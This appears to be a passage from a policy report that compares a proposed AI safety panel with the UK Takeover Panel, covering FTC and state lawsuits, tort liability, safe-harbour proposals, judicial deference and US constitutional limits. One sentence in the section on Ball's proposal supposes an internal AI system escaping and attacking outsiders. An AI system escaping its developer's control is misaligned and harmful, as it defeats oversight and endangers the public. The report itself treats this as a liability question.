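AI developers have similar reasons to sue each other. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, sued OpenAI in 2024 for allegedly abandoning its founding mission, and asked a court to block its conversion into a for-profit business. OpenAI countersued in 2025, accusing him of using bad-faith tactics to slow it down. The dispute was about OpenAI's structure, not its testing or safeguards, but a company that wanted to delay a rival's release could also sue over a broken safety commitment.

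A panel could deal with this fairly well if its members agreed to bring complaints about one another to it first and accept its rulings. But their agreement could not limit the powers of a state attorney general or a federal agency, so a developer could still complain to officials about a competitor.

### How often takeovers end up in court

Armour and Skeel used a commercial database of deals to count hostile bids for publicly traded companies between 1990 and 2005. The database recorded litigation in 106 of 312 American bids (33.9%), but in only two of 187 British ones (about 1.1%, which they misprint as 0.1%). On these figures, litigation was roughly thirty times as common in the United States.

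In *Takeover Litigation*, a doctoral thesis at Durham University, Morley (2017) found an even larger gap, with 87% of American takeovers leading to litigation, compared with less than 1% of British ones. Her British figure comes from her own search for cases recorded since 1960, and her American figure from existing studies. Her rates cover takeovers in general, whereas Armour and Skeel looked only at hostile ones and counted litigation only if a database listed it as part of the deal. Her American rate is therefore not comparable with their 34%, and the difference doesn't show that litigation rose.

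Both studies find that British takeovers very rarely go to court, but the Panel is only part of the reason. Morley found that most American suits come from the target's shareholders, who typically accuse their own directors of disclosing too little about the deal. These suits differ from tactical suits between a bidder and a target.

Morley gives four explanations for the gap. One is the Panel and its Code. Another is that American shareholders have more grounds to sue. A third is that they can bring class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of many and the lawyers can recover their fees, while British shareholders usually have to sue on the company's behalf. The last is a difference in attitudes to litigation, which is harder to measure. She still concludes that the Panel and the Code do much to suppress litigation.

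A new AI panel in the United States would probably reduce tactical suits between its members. It is unlikely to bring litigation down to British rates, because Americans would still have class actions, lawyers who profit from them and a habit of suing.

A panel could also reduce what companies pay lawyers to prepare for suits that might never reach court. Armour and Skeel found that five leading American takeover law firms earned between $2.0 million and $3.8 million per equity partner in 2004–05, compared with $1.2 million to $2.0 million at five British firms. This is weak evidence because, as they acknowledge, many other things affect a law firm's profits.

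### People harmed by a model

The takeover comparison is weakest for people outside the industry. Most takeover disputes are between bidders, targets and shareholders, who are all involved in the same bid and can benefit from a quick decision. Someone injured by an AI system has usually not agreed to anything, and a private panel's ruling that the model was safe to release cannot take away that person's right to sue.

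A panel also rules before the injury occurs. Its ruling can prevent a dangerous release, but a person who has already been harmed wants compensation. A panel could require its members to pay into a fund, and many victims might prefer a quick payment to years in court. But victims could still refuse the payment and sue, unless a statute barred them from doing so.

These suits already make up much of the litigation over AI safety. OpenAI faces dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Families have brought wrongful-death claims alleging that ChatGPT contributed to a relative's death. The claims remain unproven, and most concern how a chatbot responds to vulnerable users rather than the catastrophic harms that safety frameworks cover. A panel that ruled only on catastrophic risk would therefore leave nearly all of them in court.

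### How the FTC can enforce a voluntary promise

A company can break the law by misleading people about whether it keeps a voluntary promise. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. If a developer advertised that it tested every model for dangerous capabilities and then released one without testing it, the FTC could bring a case without an AI-specific law.

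The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the White House accord might become enforceable in this way because the companies made their commitments publicly. It points out that nobody has said whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action. It is also unclear whether the government would wait for the result of an FTC lawsuit before using other tools, such as export controls.

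It is hard to prove that a company broke a vague promise, and a company that openly changes its policy has probably not deceived anyone about what it will do from then on. Anthropic announced that it was dropping its pledge to pause, so the FTC would struggle to show that the change was deceptive. A developer could also argue that few customers read safety frameworks, although the FTC normally presumes that an explicit claim matters to buyers.

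The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim unless the company has also broken a more specific rule. It usually obtains an order, often through a settlement, and can seek penalties if the company later violates it. In 2012, Facebook settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises. In 2019, seven years after that order, it agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of violating the settlement.

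Getting money back for customers is also slow. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the FTC's power to seek injunctions does not let it make companies repay money. The FTC normally has to win an order through its own proceedings before it can seek repayment in court. FTC orders often last 20 years and may require regular outside assessments, so an order could make a developer's voluntary audits compulsory.

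The FTC can ask a court for an injunction while its case continues, but an injunction against deception would normally stop the misleading claim, not the model's release. A developer could comply by withdrawing its promise and still release the model. The FTC's separate power over unfair practices could apply to the release itself, but the FTC would have to show a likely and substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the product's benefits did not outweigh. This would require evidence about the model's dangers, much as a panel's ruling would.

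### The FTC investigation and the state lawsuits

On 30 September 2026, the day after the accord's signing, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It had opened the investigation in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. An FTC official said the investigation concerned alleged unfair or deceptive acts and potential harm to consumers, according to The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

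On 14 October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, as Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* says the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies told customers with what they did. The FTC reportedly also plans to seek testimony from top executives and send demands to other organisations.

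The FTC confirmed the investigation but did not say whether it had found any violations or what action might follow (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson also sits on the White House's AI task force, so he is helping to shape the policy that follows the accord while his agency investigates two of the accord's signatories.

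On the same day as the subpoenas, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts under consumer protection laws. They allege that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that endangered children and other vulnerable users (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). Florida had already sued in June.

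The eight states want civil penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims, and some want OpenAI to delete data about minors, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). The complaints also mention cybersecurity incidents, which are a little more relevant to frontier safety commitments. OpenAI replied that it has strong protections for young users and wants state policies that apply to the whole industry, not just one company.

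The states will have to prove their claims, but the suits show that officials can act on public statements about safety without waiting for an AI statute. A drawback of relying on general laws is that eight courts could reach different conclusions about what OpenAI should have told its users, and a developer's lawyers might respond by advising it to promise less. A panel could require minimum promises and interpret them consistently, but states could still sue its members for misleading the public.

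### Limits on private suits

The state AI safety laws leave enforcement to officials and give the public little power to sue. New York's RAISE Act, for example, creates no private right of action (a right for individuals to sue over a violation). One exception is that whistleblowers can sue under SB 53.

These limits sensibly prevent competitors from using the statute to delay a release and protect developers from thousands of suits over missing details in a published document. But if the Attorney General lacks the staff or the will to act, nobody else can enforce the law. This makes it especially important that the public can find out what the Attorney General is doing.

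An injured person can still bring a tort claim, a civil claim for compensation for a wrongful injury. The usual claim is negligence, or failure to take reasonable care. A developer's violation of its own safety framework could help prove negligence, but the claimant would also have to show that the failure caused the injury. That may be very difficult if a criminal used several AI systems or could have found the same information elsewhere.

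Some members of Congress want to make private suits easier in cases beyond hacking by AI agents. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let individuals and public officials sue developers in federal court. They could sue on grounds including defective design, failure to warn and breach of an express warranty. An express warranty could cover some specific promises about safety. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse in January, when Durbin retires.

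*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that the EU abandoned a proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025. But member states have until 9 December 2026 to write a revised Product Liability Directive into national law. It treats software as a product and makes it easier for injured people to claim compensation for defects. A company can face such a claim even if it has a compliant safety framework and follows the Code of Practice.

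### Suing a panel and using its findings

A panel that blocks a release could cost a developer billions of dollars, so the panel needs some protection from lawsuits. American courts have given FINRA and the stock exchanges absolute immunity from damages when they act as regulators, because they do work that a government agency would otherwise do. The immunity applies even when they are alleged to have acted badly, but it does not cover their commercial activities. In *Weissman v. NASD* (2007), a federal appeals court refused immunity to FINRA's predecessor over advertisements that allegedly promoted a stock.

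The Takeover Panel has similar but narrower protection. Section 961 of the Companies Act 2006 shields it from damages for carrying out its functions, unless it acts in bad faith or breaches human rights law. In both countries, a company can still ask a court to review a decision even when it cannot claim damages.

A supervised SRO for AI might receive the same immunity, especially if Congress wrote it into the statute. A purely voluntary panel could not count on that immunity, because the government would not have delegated any power to it. The panel's members could promise in their contracts not to sue, but a company outside the panel could still bring an antitrust claim if the panel's decision shut it out of the market.

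Immunity would also prevent people harmed by a model from claiming damages from the SRO that cleared it. The SRO's staff could make difficult decisions without fearing bankruptcy, but they would also face one less penalty for carelessness. This would make it more important to have a supervisor that can investigate and correct the SRO.

The findings could be useful in court. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already have some legal force in the United States, because courts consider industry customs and standards when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. The Cato Institute suggests that the accord could become an industry standard that courts apply even to companies that never signed it, although litigation would take time to settle this.

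If a panel found that a developer had breached its framework, the developer would be in a weaker position if someone then sued. A ruling in the developer's favour would help its defence but not guarantee success. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owners at fault for not having a working radio receiver, even though most tugboats did not have one. An industry therefore cannot protect itself from negligence claims by agreeing on low standards.

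This creates a problem for a panel that is supposed to rule quickly. If the panel's findings can support a large damages claim, a developer has much more to lose from an adverse ruling. The developer may withhold documents, bring more lawyers and appeal decisions that it would otherwise accept. The Takeover Panel avoids some of these problems because breaking the Code does not create a new right to sue.

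Congress could stop claimants from using a panel's conclusions in court while leaving them free to obtain the underlying facts. A similar federal rule already prevents parties to a damages suit from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of an accident. Such a rule for panels would encourage developers to cooperate, but an injured person would have to pay experts to establish what the panel had already found. California's SB 813 takes a middle course, making a qualifying audit relevant in court but not conclusive.

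### Ball's proposal to exchange certification for legal protection

Dean Ball, an AI policy researcher, would offer developers protection from lawsuits to persuade them to accept private regulation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a government commission that would license several private bodies with technical expertise and independence from the industry. Each body would write its own safety and security standards, certify developers that met them, and audit those developers once a year.

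A certified developer could not be sued in tort for harm that others caused by misusing its model. It would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if its private regulator withdrew certification for non-compliance. To discourage developers from choosing the most lenient regulator, the commission could revoke a negligent regulator's licence, which would end protection for every developer that regulator had certified.

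Even with this protection, developers would remain liable for harm from their own use of a model, such as an attack on outsiders by an internal system that escaped. The protection therefore probably would not cover the July break-in at Hugging Face. Claims under consumer protection and civil rights statutes would also remain, so the eight states could still bring their suits against OpenAI.

Ball's main argument is that AI is becoming a basic technology like electricity or the telephone. A victim of phone fraud cannot normally sue the telephone company. Ball thinks that if AI developers were liable for everything people did with their models, they could face almost unlimited claims for harms they could not realistically prevent.

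He also doubts that juries would set good safety standards. Most tort cases settle or are dismissed, so they produce few precedents. Juries also sometimes award very different sums for similar injuries. Claimants have a reason to sue the richest company instead of the one most at fault. His example is Manus, a Chinese AI agent built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business used Manus in a way that injured someone, Anthropic would be the easiest company for an American to sue, even if it had done little wrong.

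These are reasonable criticisms of tort law, but the comparison with telephones is less convincing. A telephone company doesn't usually give callers expert help with a crime, whereas a frontier model might, and its developer can train it to refuse. Kierans and colleagues prefer to compare AI developers to nuclear operators, who remain liable for harm caused by third parties if they failed to provide adequate security. They argue AI developers should likewise remain responsible for misuse of their systems.

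The proposal would also leave some victims without compensation. The person who misused the model might be poor, anonymous or in another country, and the victim could no longer recover anything from a developer that was merely careless. Ball notes that only about half of the money paid in tort cases reaches victims, while a federal scheme for vaccine injuries delivers an estimated 85%. But the vaccine scheme pays people who give up the ordinary route to court, and his proposal includes no fund for victims.

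The protection would not end litigation over misuse either. Victims' lawyers would have a strong incentive to allege gross negligence or recklessness, since proving either would remove the protection. Courts might dismiss weak cases sooner, but in serious ones they would still have to examine what the developer knew and which safeguards it had chosen. If one regulator certified most of the leading developers, the commission might also hesitate to revoke its licence after one of them caused harm, because doing so would expose all of them to lawsuits.

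Ball suggests softer versions that would answer some of these objections. The full protection could apply only below a certain level of harm, such as $500 million in property damage or a set number of deaths. Above that level, courts could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise, or the protection could end. A presumption seems better for the public, because it rewards certification and still lets a victim with good evidence win. Ball accepts that some developers might not join if the protection were weakened this way.

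The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the American nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to it, and is meant to compensate victims quickly. Kierans and colleagues suggest that a similar cap could persuade AI developers to seek certification from a federal body. Unlike Ball's full safe harbour, a cap would leave some money for victims, although a catastrophe could cause far more damage than the insurance covered.

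## How far courts defer to panels and regulators

A quick ruling is worth much less if the loser can have a judge decide the whole question again. British courts settled how to treat the Takeover Panel in 1986, when it still had no legal powers of its own, and have largely kept to that approach.

### The Datafin case

In the dispute, Norton Opax and Datafin were rival bidders for McCorquodale, an English printing company. Some of McCorquodale's managers had set up Datafin with backing from the American firm Prudential-Bache. According to the Court of Appeal's *R v Panel on Takeovers and Mergers ex parte Datafin plc* (1987), Datafin's final offer was 315 pence a share in cash. Norton Opax offered either its own shares, which were then worth more than Datafin's offer, or 303.3 pence in cash.

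On 17 November 1986, the Kuwait Investment Office bought about 2.4 million McCorquodale shares at 315.5 pence and used them to accept Norton Opax's offer. It had also helped underwrite the offer, for a fee of about £350,000 if the bid succeeded and £35,000 if it failed. Three days later, Norton Opax announced that it had won 50.2% of the shares. Datafin complained that Norton Opax and the Kuwait Investment Office were secretly working together. If they were, the Code would normally have required Norton Opax to raise its offer to the price the Kuwait Investment Office had paid.

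The Panel heard evidence from the Kuwait Investment Office, accepted that the Office had bought the shares as an investment, and dismissed the complaint on 24 November. The next morning Datafin asked a judge for permission to seek judicial review. The judge refused, and the Court of Appeal began hearing the case that afternoon. After four days of argument, the court announced that Datafin had lost. It announced the result before giving its reasons because investors could already trade Norton Opax's new shares, and doubt about the case might have affected their price. It gave its reasons on 5 December.

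The Panel had argued that the courts could not review its decisions. Judges normally reviewed bodies that got their power from a statute or from the Crown. The Panel got its power from neither, and it had no contract with the companies it regulated. Its lawyers also warned that companies would use court applications to delay bids, and that even a hopeless application would unsettle the market until a judge dismissed it.

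All three judges decided that they could review the Panel. Sir John Donaldson, who gave the main judgment, pointed to the Panel's official support. The Stock Exchange treated a member's breach of the Code as misconduct. It could also refuse to list an offender's shares, and listing was by then a statutory function. In 1983, the Department of Trade and Industry left detailed takeover rules out of its regulations because it preferred to rely on the Code. The Panel was therefore performing a public duty as part of the government's system of regulation, and its power did not come only from the consent of the people it ruled on.

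Lord Justice Lloyd thought that self-regulation made judicial review more appropriate, since nobody else regulated the Panel. A company could not avoid the Code by declining to join, as it might avoid a club's rules. At the time, a company whose complaint the Panel had dismissed had no right to appeal within the Panel.

The test for whether courts can review a panel's decisions is rather vague. Administrative Law Matters' *Datafin Redux*, citing a later case, accepts that asking whether a decision has a sufficient "public element" may be close to circular. But under the court's reasoning in *Datafin*, a British AI panel with no statutory basis would probably be open to judicial review if ministers relied on it instead of legislating.

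### Why the court would normally wait

Donaldson then explained why a court should rarely interfere while a bid was in progress. His argument had three premises:

1. The Panel has a special function. It writes the rules, interprets them, advises on them and punishes breaches, so a judge has little basis for claiming to understand them better.
2. Takeovers move quickly and shares trade throughout, so even a short lawsuit can affect the result.
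3. Thousands of people outside the dispute buy and sell shares on the assumption that the Panel's rulings are valid.

He concluded that judges should normally let a ruling take effect and consider any complaint later, a role he called "historic rather than contemporaneous". If the Panel had made a mistake, the court would usually issue a declaration, a formal statement of the correct legal position, so that the Panel would not repeat the mistake. The declaration could also relieve someone of a disciplinary penalty, but it would not normally reopen the bid.

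A ruling therefore stays in force until a court sets it aside, even if it is badly wrong. Donaldson told the Panel and the parties to ignore any application for permission to seek review, since otherwise a company could hold up a bid just by filing one. He also thought judges should give the Panel considerable freedom to interpret its own rules, which it could change anyway, unless its reading would mislead an ordinary user of the market. He expected to quash a decision outright only if the Panel had treated someone unfairly.

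The facts of the case gave him a good example of the Panel's expertise. The Kuwait Investment Office had bought its shares through one of Norton Opax's own brokers, which might look suspicious to an outsider. The Panel knew that investors often did this during a bid because that broker knew the market best.

These were expectations about how judges would use their discretion, and Donaldson said that they did not bind later courts. They still removed much of the reason for tactical litigation, because a bidder that sued and won a year later might get a better rule for future takeovers but would not get the company.

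### What Guinness added

The premise about speed does not apply when the Panel disciplines someone after a bid, as Lord Donaldson made clear in the Court of Appeal in *R v Panel on Take-overs and Mergers, ex parte Guinness Plc* (1988). Guinness, the brewer, competed with Argyll to buy the drinks company Distillers in early 1986. The Panel did not have enough evidence to act during the bid. In August and September 1987, it refused to postpone a hearing on whether Guinness had broken the Code, although government inspectors were still investigating the takeover. Guinness asked the courts to review that refusal.

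Donaldson complained that academic writers had misunderstood *Datafin*. In his view, a court should usually not intervene during a bid. When the Panel imposes discipline afterwards, it has time to deliberate, and the court returns to its traditional job of protecting individuals from abuse of power. The Guinness hearing fell between the two, because the Panel was belatedly trying to do what it would have done during the bid if it had known the facts.

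Donaldson also doubted that the usual grounds of review, which are illegality, irrationality and unfair procedure, suited the Panel. It is hard for a court to say that a body has misread a rule when the body writes and interprets that rule itself, or that it has considered something irrelevant when its job includes deciding what is relevant. He suggested looking at the case "in the round" and asking whether something had gone wrong that was serious enough for a court to intervene. The court dismissed Guinness's appeal.

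This approach suits an unusual body, but it makes the outcome of a challenge harder to predict. An AI panel could reduce this uncertainty by publishing its procedures and giving written reasons, which a judge could check without having to test a model.

### Panel v King

When Parliament gave the Panel legal powers in 2006, it left judicial review in place. The explanatory notes to the *Companies Act 2006* (2006) say so expressly and cite *Datafin*. In *Part 28 Takeovers etc* (2024), section 954 covers the Panel's power to order compensation, section 955 covers its power to ask a court to enforce its rulings, and section 956 bars private suits for breaking the Code.

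Section 955, which lets courts order people to obey the Panel's rulings, could bring back the litigation that *Datafin* had discouraged. A person who disobeys a court order can face severe penalties, as company law professor Paul Davies explains in *Enforcing the Takeover Panel's Decisions* (Oxford Faculty of Law). A judge might therefore insist on examining the Panel's ruling closely before ordering anyone to obey it.

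The test case involved Dave King, a businessman living in South Africa who wanted control of Rangers, the Scottish football club. The Takeover Panel's *Ruling of the Hearings Committee* (2019) describes how he and three other investors bought shares between 31 December 2014 and 2 January 2015. One of them, George Letham, had emailed King to remind him that they would have to make an offer to the other shareholders if their combined stake reached 30%. King still bought shares, through a British Virgin Islands company owned by a family trust, and the group ended up with 34.05%.

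When the Panel's Executive telephoned him a week later, King denied having discussed the purchases with Letham in advance, but emails from his brokers contradicted him. In June 2016, the Executive ruled that the four had acted together and that King had to offer 20 pence a share for the rest of the company. The Hearings Committee upheld the ruling in December, as did the Takeover Appeal Board on 13 March 2017. King still made no offer, so the Panel used section 955 for the first time.

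King's main argument in the Court of Session, Scotland's highest civil court, was that he did not have the money. Scottish Legal News' *Rangers chairman ordered to make £11m share offer* reports that the judge found "no merit" in his claim to be penniless. The judge ordered him to make the offer on 22 December 2017. King appealed, and three judges ruled against him on 28 February 2018.

The judges held that section 955 exists to enforce the Panel's rulings, not to provide another appeal against them. The Panel's findings of fact bound the court unless they contained serious errors on their face. A court could refuse to enforce a ruling, for example if the bidder had become insolvent or somebody else had made an offer since the Panel's last decision, but the judges expected this to be rare. They accepted this limited role partly because King had already appealed twice within the Panel's system,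 the second time to an independent body that included experienced lawyers.

King used the same argument about money to try to reopen a question he had already lost. He said that the trust controlled the shares and the funds. If true, this would also have cast doubt on the finding that he had acted with the others. The judges accepted the Panel's conclusion that King controlled the shares and the funds in practice. Without that deference, he could have turned the enforcement case into a new hearing on the original purchases.

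King was slow to comply even after the courts supported the Panel. A company linked to him announced an offer in March 2018 but did not provide the required confirmation from a bank or adviser that it had the cash. The Panel began proceedings for contempt of court in April. King then argued that the Panel needed the agreement of Scotland's chief prosecutor to bring them. Wolffe (2018) rejected that argument in November, in *Takeovers and Mergers, Petition of the Panel of Takeovers and Mergers*. King then promised the court to make a proper offer, and the company published it on 25 January 2019. The offer lapsed because too few shareholders accepted it.

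The case lasted just over four years. The Executive's investigation took 17 months and the internal appeals took nine. Court proceedings and King's resistance to the order took up the remaining 22 months. Once that order was final, he found a source of money within about a month, which the Hearings Committee took as evidence that he could have paid much earlier.

Davies points out that King did not depend on access to the London market, so cold-shouldering was a weak threat. The committee cold-shouldered him for four years anyway. An AI panel would have the same problem with a foreign developer that publishes its weights and sells little in the panel's country. Courts that defer to the panel can save it from arguing the case twice, but a court order is useful only if the developer has money, staff or business within the court's reach.

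### The claim of 2024

The second case under section 955 came from the MWB affair, in which managers had secretly bought control of their own company. The three managers did not pay the compensation, which had grown with interest to about £44 million, plus £850,000 for the cost of distributing it. The Panel brought its claim in August 2024, and a specialist insolvency judge at the High Court in London made the order on 28 November (Briggs, 2024).

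Like the Scottish judges, Briggs took the Panel's findings as the facts of the case, but he was less willing to say that courts would nearly always enforce its rulings. Under the Act, a court "may" make an order, and he thought it unhelpful to add that judges should refuse only in rare or exceptional cases. In his view, they should weigh the relevant factors, including how thorough the investigation was and whether the person had already appealed.

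One manager said he could not pay, but Briggs gave this little weight because people could otherwise avoid the Code by arranging to have no money. The other two had been bankrupt since 2022. Briggs observed that an order against a bankrupt person would sometimes be pointless because the creditors would have to claim through the bankruptcy anyway. Nobody had argued the point, so he made the order against all three.

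This deference is slightly weaker than in *King*, though it produced the same result in about three months. It is still uncertain how much the shareholders will receive, and a court that accepts every finding a panel makes may still be unable to undo the harm.

### Deference to American agencies

Courts give the Takeover Panel the most freedom when it interprets its own rules. American agencies recently lost much of their equivalent freedom to interpret statutes. Under *Chevron* (1984), courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

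In Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024), owners of herring boats challenged a federal agency's rule that made them pay for the observers who monitored their catch, at an estimated cost of up to $710 a day. The statute allowed the agency to require observers but did not say whether these owners had to pay for them. The Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. They can give weight to the agency's view if it is persuasive, but they do not have to accept it. An AI statute could easily have the same gap. If Congress required outside evaluations without saying who should pay, a court would decide that question without deferring to the Commerce Department.

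Courts still defer to agencies in some ways after *Loper Bright*. They generally uphold an agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, and its policy choices if they are reasonable and well explained. Congress can also tell an agency to define a term or fill in the details of a law, in which case judges mainly check that the agency has stayed within its limits. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), on the storage of nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said that judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Predicting what an AI model might help someone do is probably that kind of prediction.

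Under the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, a judge would decide what "imminent catastrophic risk" means, but would probably accept the Commerce Secretary's findings about a model's abilities if good tests supported them. The department would get less deference under Anthropic's draft, because it would have to persuade a judge before stopping a model. Under SB 53, courts usually have no official decision to defer to, because the Attorney General sues and the court decides whether the developer broke the law.

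A supervised SRO would benefit from judicial deference mainly through its supervisor. When a broker appeals against a FINRA penalty, the SEC reviews the evidence afresh. If the case then goes to court, the judges treat the SEC's factual findings as conclusive as long as substantial evidence supports them. An AI SRO would therefore need a supervisor that understood the tests, because otherwise a developer could attack the supervisor's reasoning even if the SRO had done its work well.

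American judges are also readier to intervene early. A company usually has to wait for a final decision, but it can then ask a court to suspend that decision during the lawsuit. It must normally show that it is likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm, and the court also considers the public interest. However, the main export control statute exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary law on court review of agencies, though a company can still raise constitutional objections. If the Commerce Department relied on that statute to make Anthropic disable Fable 5, Anthropic would have had few grounds to challenge the decision.

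### Judicial review in the EU

If the European Commission ordered a developer to withdraw a model, the developer could ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision. On complex technical questions, the court checks whether the Commission followed the proper procedure, gave adequate reasons, got the facts right and avoided any manifest error, but it does not replace the Commission's judgment with its own.

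EU courts' review of Commission decisions can be demanding. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice said that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it supports the conclusion. Under this test, the Commission could not justify recalling an AI model solely on the ground that the technology is complex.

*Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) is closer to the problem of AI safety. The EU had banned an antibiotic in animal feed because it feared the drug would make some human infections harder to treat. The science was unsettled, and an official scientific committee had advised that there was no immediate risk. The court upheld the ban, holding that the EU could act before anyone had fully proved a danger, provided it had a proper scientific assessment and was not relying on speculation. The EU could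 also reject the committee's advice if it gave reasons of comparable scientific quality. On this reasoning, the Commission could restrict a model on incomplete evidence, and could probably disagree with the AI Act's scientific panel on the same condition.

Judges have much more power over fines. The AI Act lets the EU's courts cancel, reduce or increase a fine on the provider of a general-purpose model. A fine punishes past conduct, so there is less reason to hurry and more reason to protect the company. Donaldson drew a similar distinction in *Guinness*.

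The Commission's decision stays in force during a court challenge unless a judge suspends it. A judge can do so if the company has an arguable case and urgently needs protection from serious and irreparable harm, but losing money is usually not enough. A recalled model would therefore probably stay off the market during the case, which might take years. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 over rebates to computer makers, and Intel won its case against that fine only in 2024. A similar delay would make a successful challenge almost worthless to an AI developer, because its model would be obsolete by then.

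### Whether Donaldson's reasons apply to AI

An AI panel that wrote and frequently updated its own tests would have a special function much like the Takeover Panel's. Judges would have little reason to think they understood those tests better than the panel did. But the Takeover Panel had nearly two decades of experience when *Datafin* reached the court, and its members knew how brokers behaved. Frontier model testing is newer and less settled. If a few developers also dominated the AI panel, deference might protect their influence over it. Lloyd's argument that self-regulation makes review more appropriate would then be strong.

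The argument about time is weaker for a model release than for a takeover bid. Shares trade every day and a bid has a fixed timetable, whereas a developer can usually postpone a launch by a week without much harm to anyone else. The *Datafin* litigation took ten days from the first application to the full judgment. A court could hear an urgent case about a model just as quickly if the dispute was about procedure or the meaning of a rule. A dispute about biology or the reliability of a test would take longer because the judge would need expert evidence.

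The third premise was that people outside the dispute rely on a ruling. Businesses that build products on an approved model would rely on the approval, and a court that reversed it a year later could disrupt all of them. Hardly any customers would rely on a model the panel had blocked. But the outsiders who matter most are the people a dangerous model could injure. While leaving a ruling in place protects outsiders in a takeover, it may endanger them when a panel has wrongly approved a model.

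The consequences of waiting for a court to rule depend on which mistake the panel has made. If it wrongly blocks a release, a court can later declare the decision wrong and the developer can release the model. The developer will have lost money and perhaps its lead over a rival, and the panel's immunity may prevent the developer from recovering damages. If the panel wrongly allows a release, a court's declaration a year later cannot reverse a pandemic or recover weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

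The complaint in *Datafin* was that the Panel had failed to act. Donaldson said that courts should be even more reluctant to intervene in such cases, unless there was credible evidence of bad faith. This was sensible for takeovers, since a disappointed bidder always has a reason to say that its rival broke the rules. For AI, the same approach would make courts most reluctant to intervene when a panel had wrongly failed to act, which is the hardest mistake to correct.

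A statute could address this by treating decisions to block a model differently from decisions to approve one. A decision to block would stay in force during judicial review, but the court would have to hear the case within weeks, so that a developer who won could still release the model before it became obsolete. A court could briefly suspend an approval if there was serious evidence that the panel had ignored a danger or broken its own procedures. The judge would need to decide only whether the panel should reconsider the model before release, not whether the model was safe.

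Rival developers would be tempted to use such a power to delay each other. The statute could prevent this by allowing only the supervisor or another public official to ask for a suspension, and by making it expire after a fixed number of days. Officials might still abuse the power for political reasons, or fail to use it when they should. But a short delay that a judge has to approve is a fairly small burden on a developer, and the power would leave most of the panel's rulings as final as the Takeover Panel's.

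## Whether the US Constitution allows a private AI regulator

The US Constitution limits what power Congress can give a private body and who may exercise it, whereas Parliament could give the Takeover Panel almost any power it liked. The US limits are strictest for the power an AI panel would most need, which is to stop a release immediately.

### The private nondelegation doctrine

The doctrine comes largely from two coal cases. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of the coal industry set wages and hours for the rest. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), it upheld a law under which producers only proposed prices, and a government commission could approve, reject or change them.

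Under the test in the Fifth Circuit's *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026), a private body can exercise government power only if it is subordinate to a public agency that oversees its work. Courts mainly ask whether the agency must approve the body's rules, whether it can change a rule because it disagrees with the policy, and whether it reviews the body's sanctions afresh.

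The Supreme Court applied the doctrine most recently in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A private company calculated how much telephone companies should pay into a fund for affordable service. The Court allowed this because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) appointed the company's board, approved its budget, gave it directions and could review its work from scratch. The company made no policy, and its figures had no legal effect until the FCC adopted them. An AI SRO would have to judge how much risk is acceptable, so it could not rely on this case unless an agency made the final decision.

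### The horseracing cases

The closest precedent for a new SRO is the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private non-profit that Congress authorised in 2020 to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety under FTC supervision. The statute copied much of the law behind FINRA but left out the supervisor's power to rewrite rules. When people objected to the Authority's rule on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it could not question the policy.

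The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held in 2022 that this was unconstitutional. Congress then let the FTC cancel, add to or modify the Authority's rules. All three appeals courts that have considered the amended law accept the rulemaking arrangement, according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026).

They disagree about enforcement. On 11 June 2026, the Fifth Circuit struck down the Authority's enforcement powers because it could investigate, search, fine and sue without the FTC's permission. The FTC could review a fine afterwards, but the fine normally took effect in the meantime, and the FTC had no role in lawsuits. The court compared this to a city that lets car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers, subject to review by the mayor, where most people would say that the enthusiasts were enforcing the law.

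The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, reached the opposite conclusion in December 2025. It relied on the FTC's power to review sanctions afresh and to make rules restricting how the Authority investigates. The Fifth Circuit replied that an agency cannot use a rule to change how Congress divided enforcement powers. The Eighth Circuit had sided with the Sixth in 2024, but the Supreme Court told it to reconsider after *Consumers' Research*.

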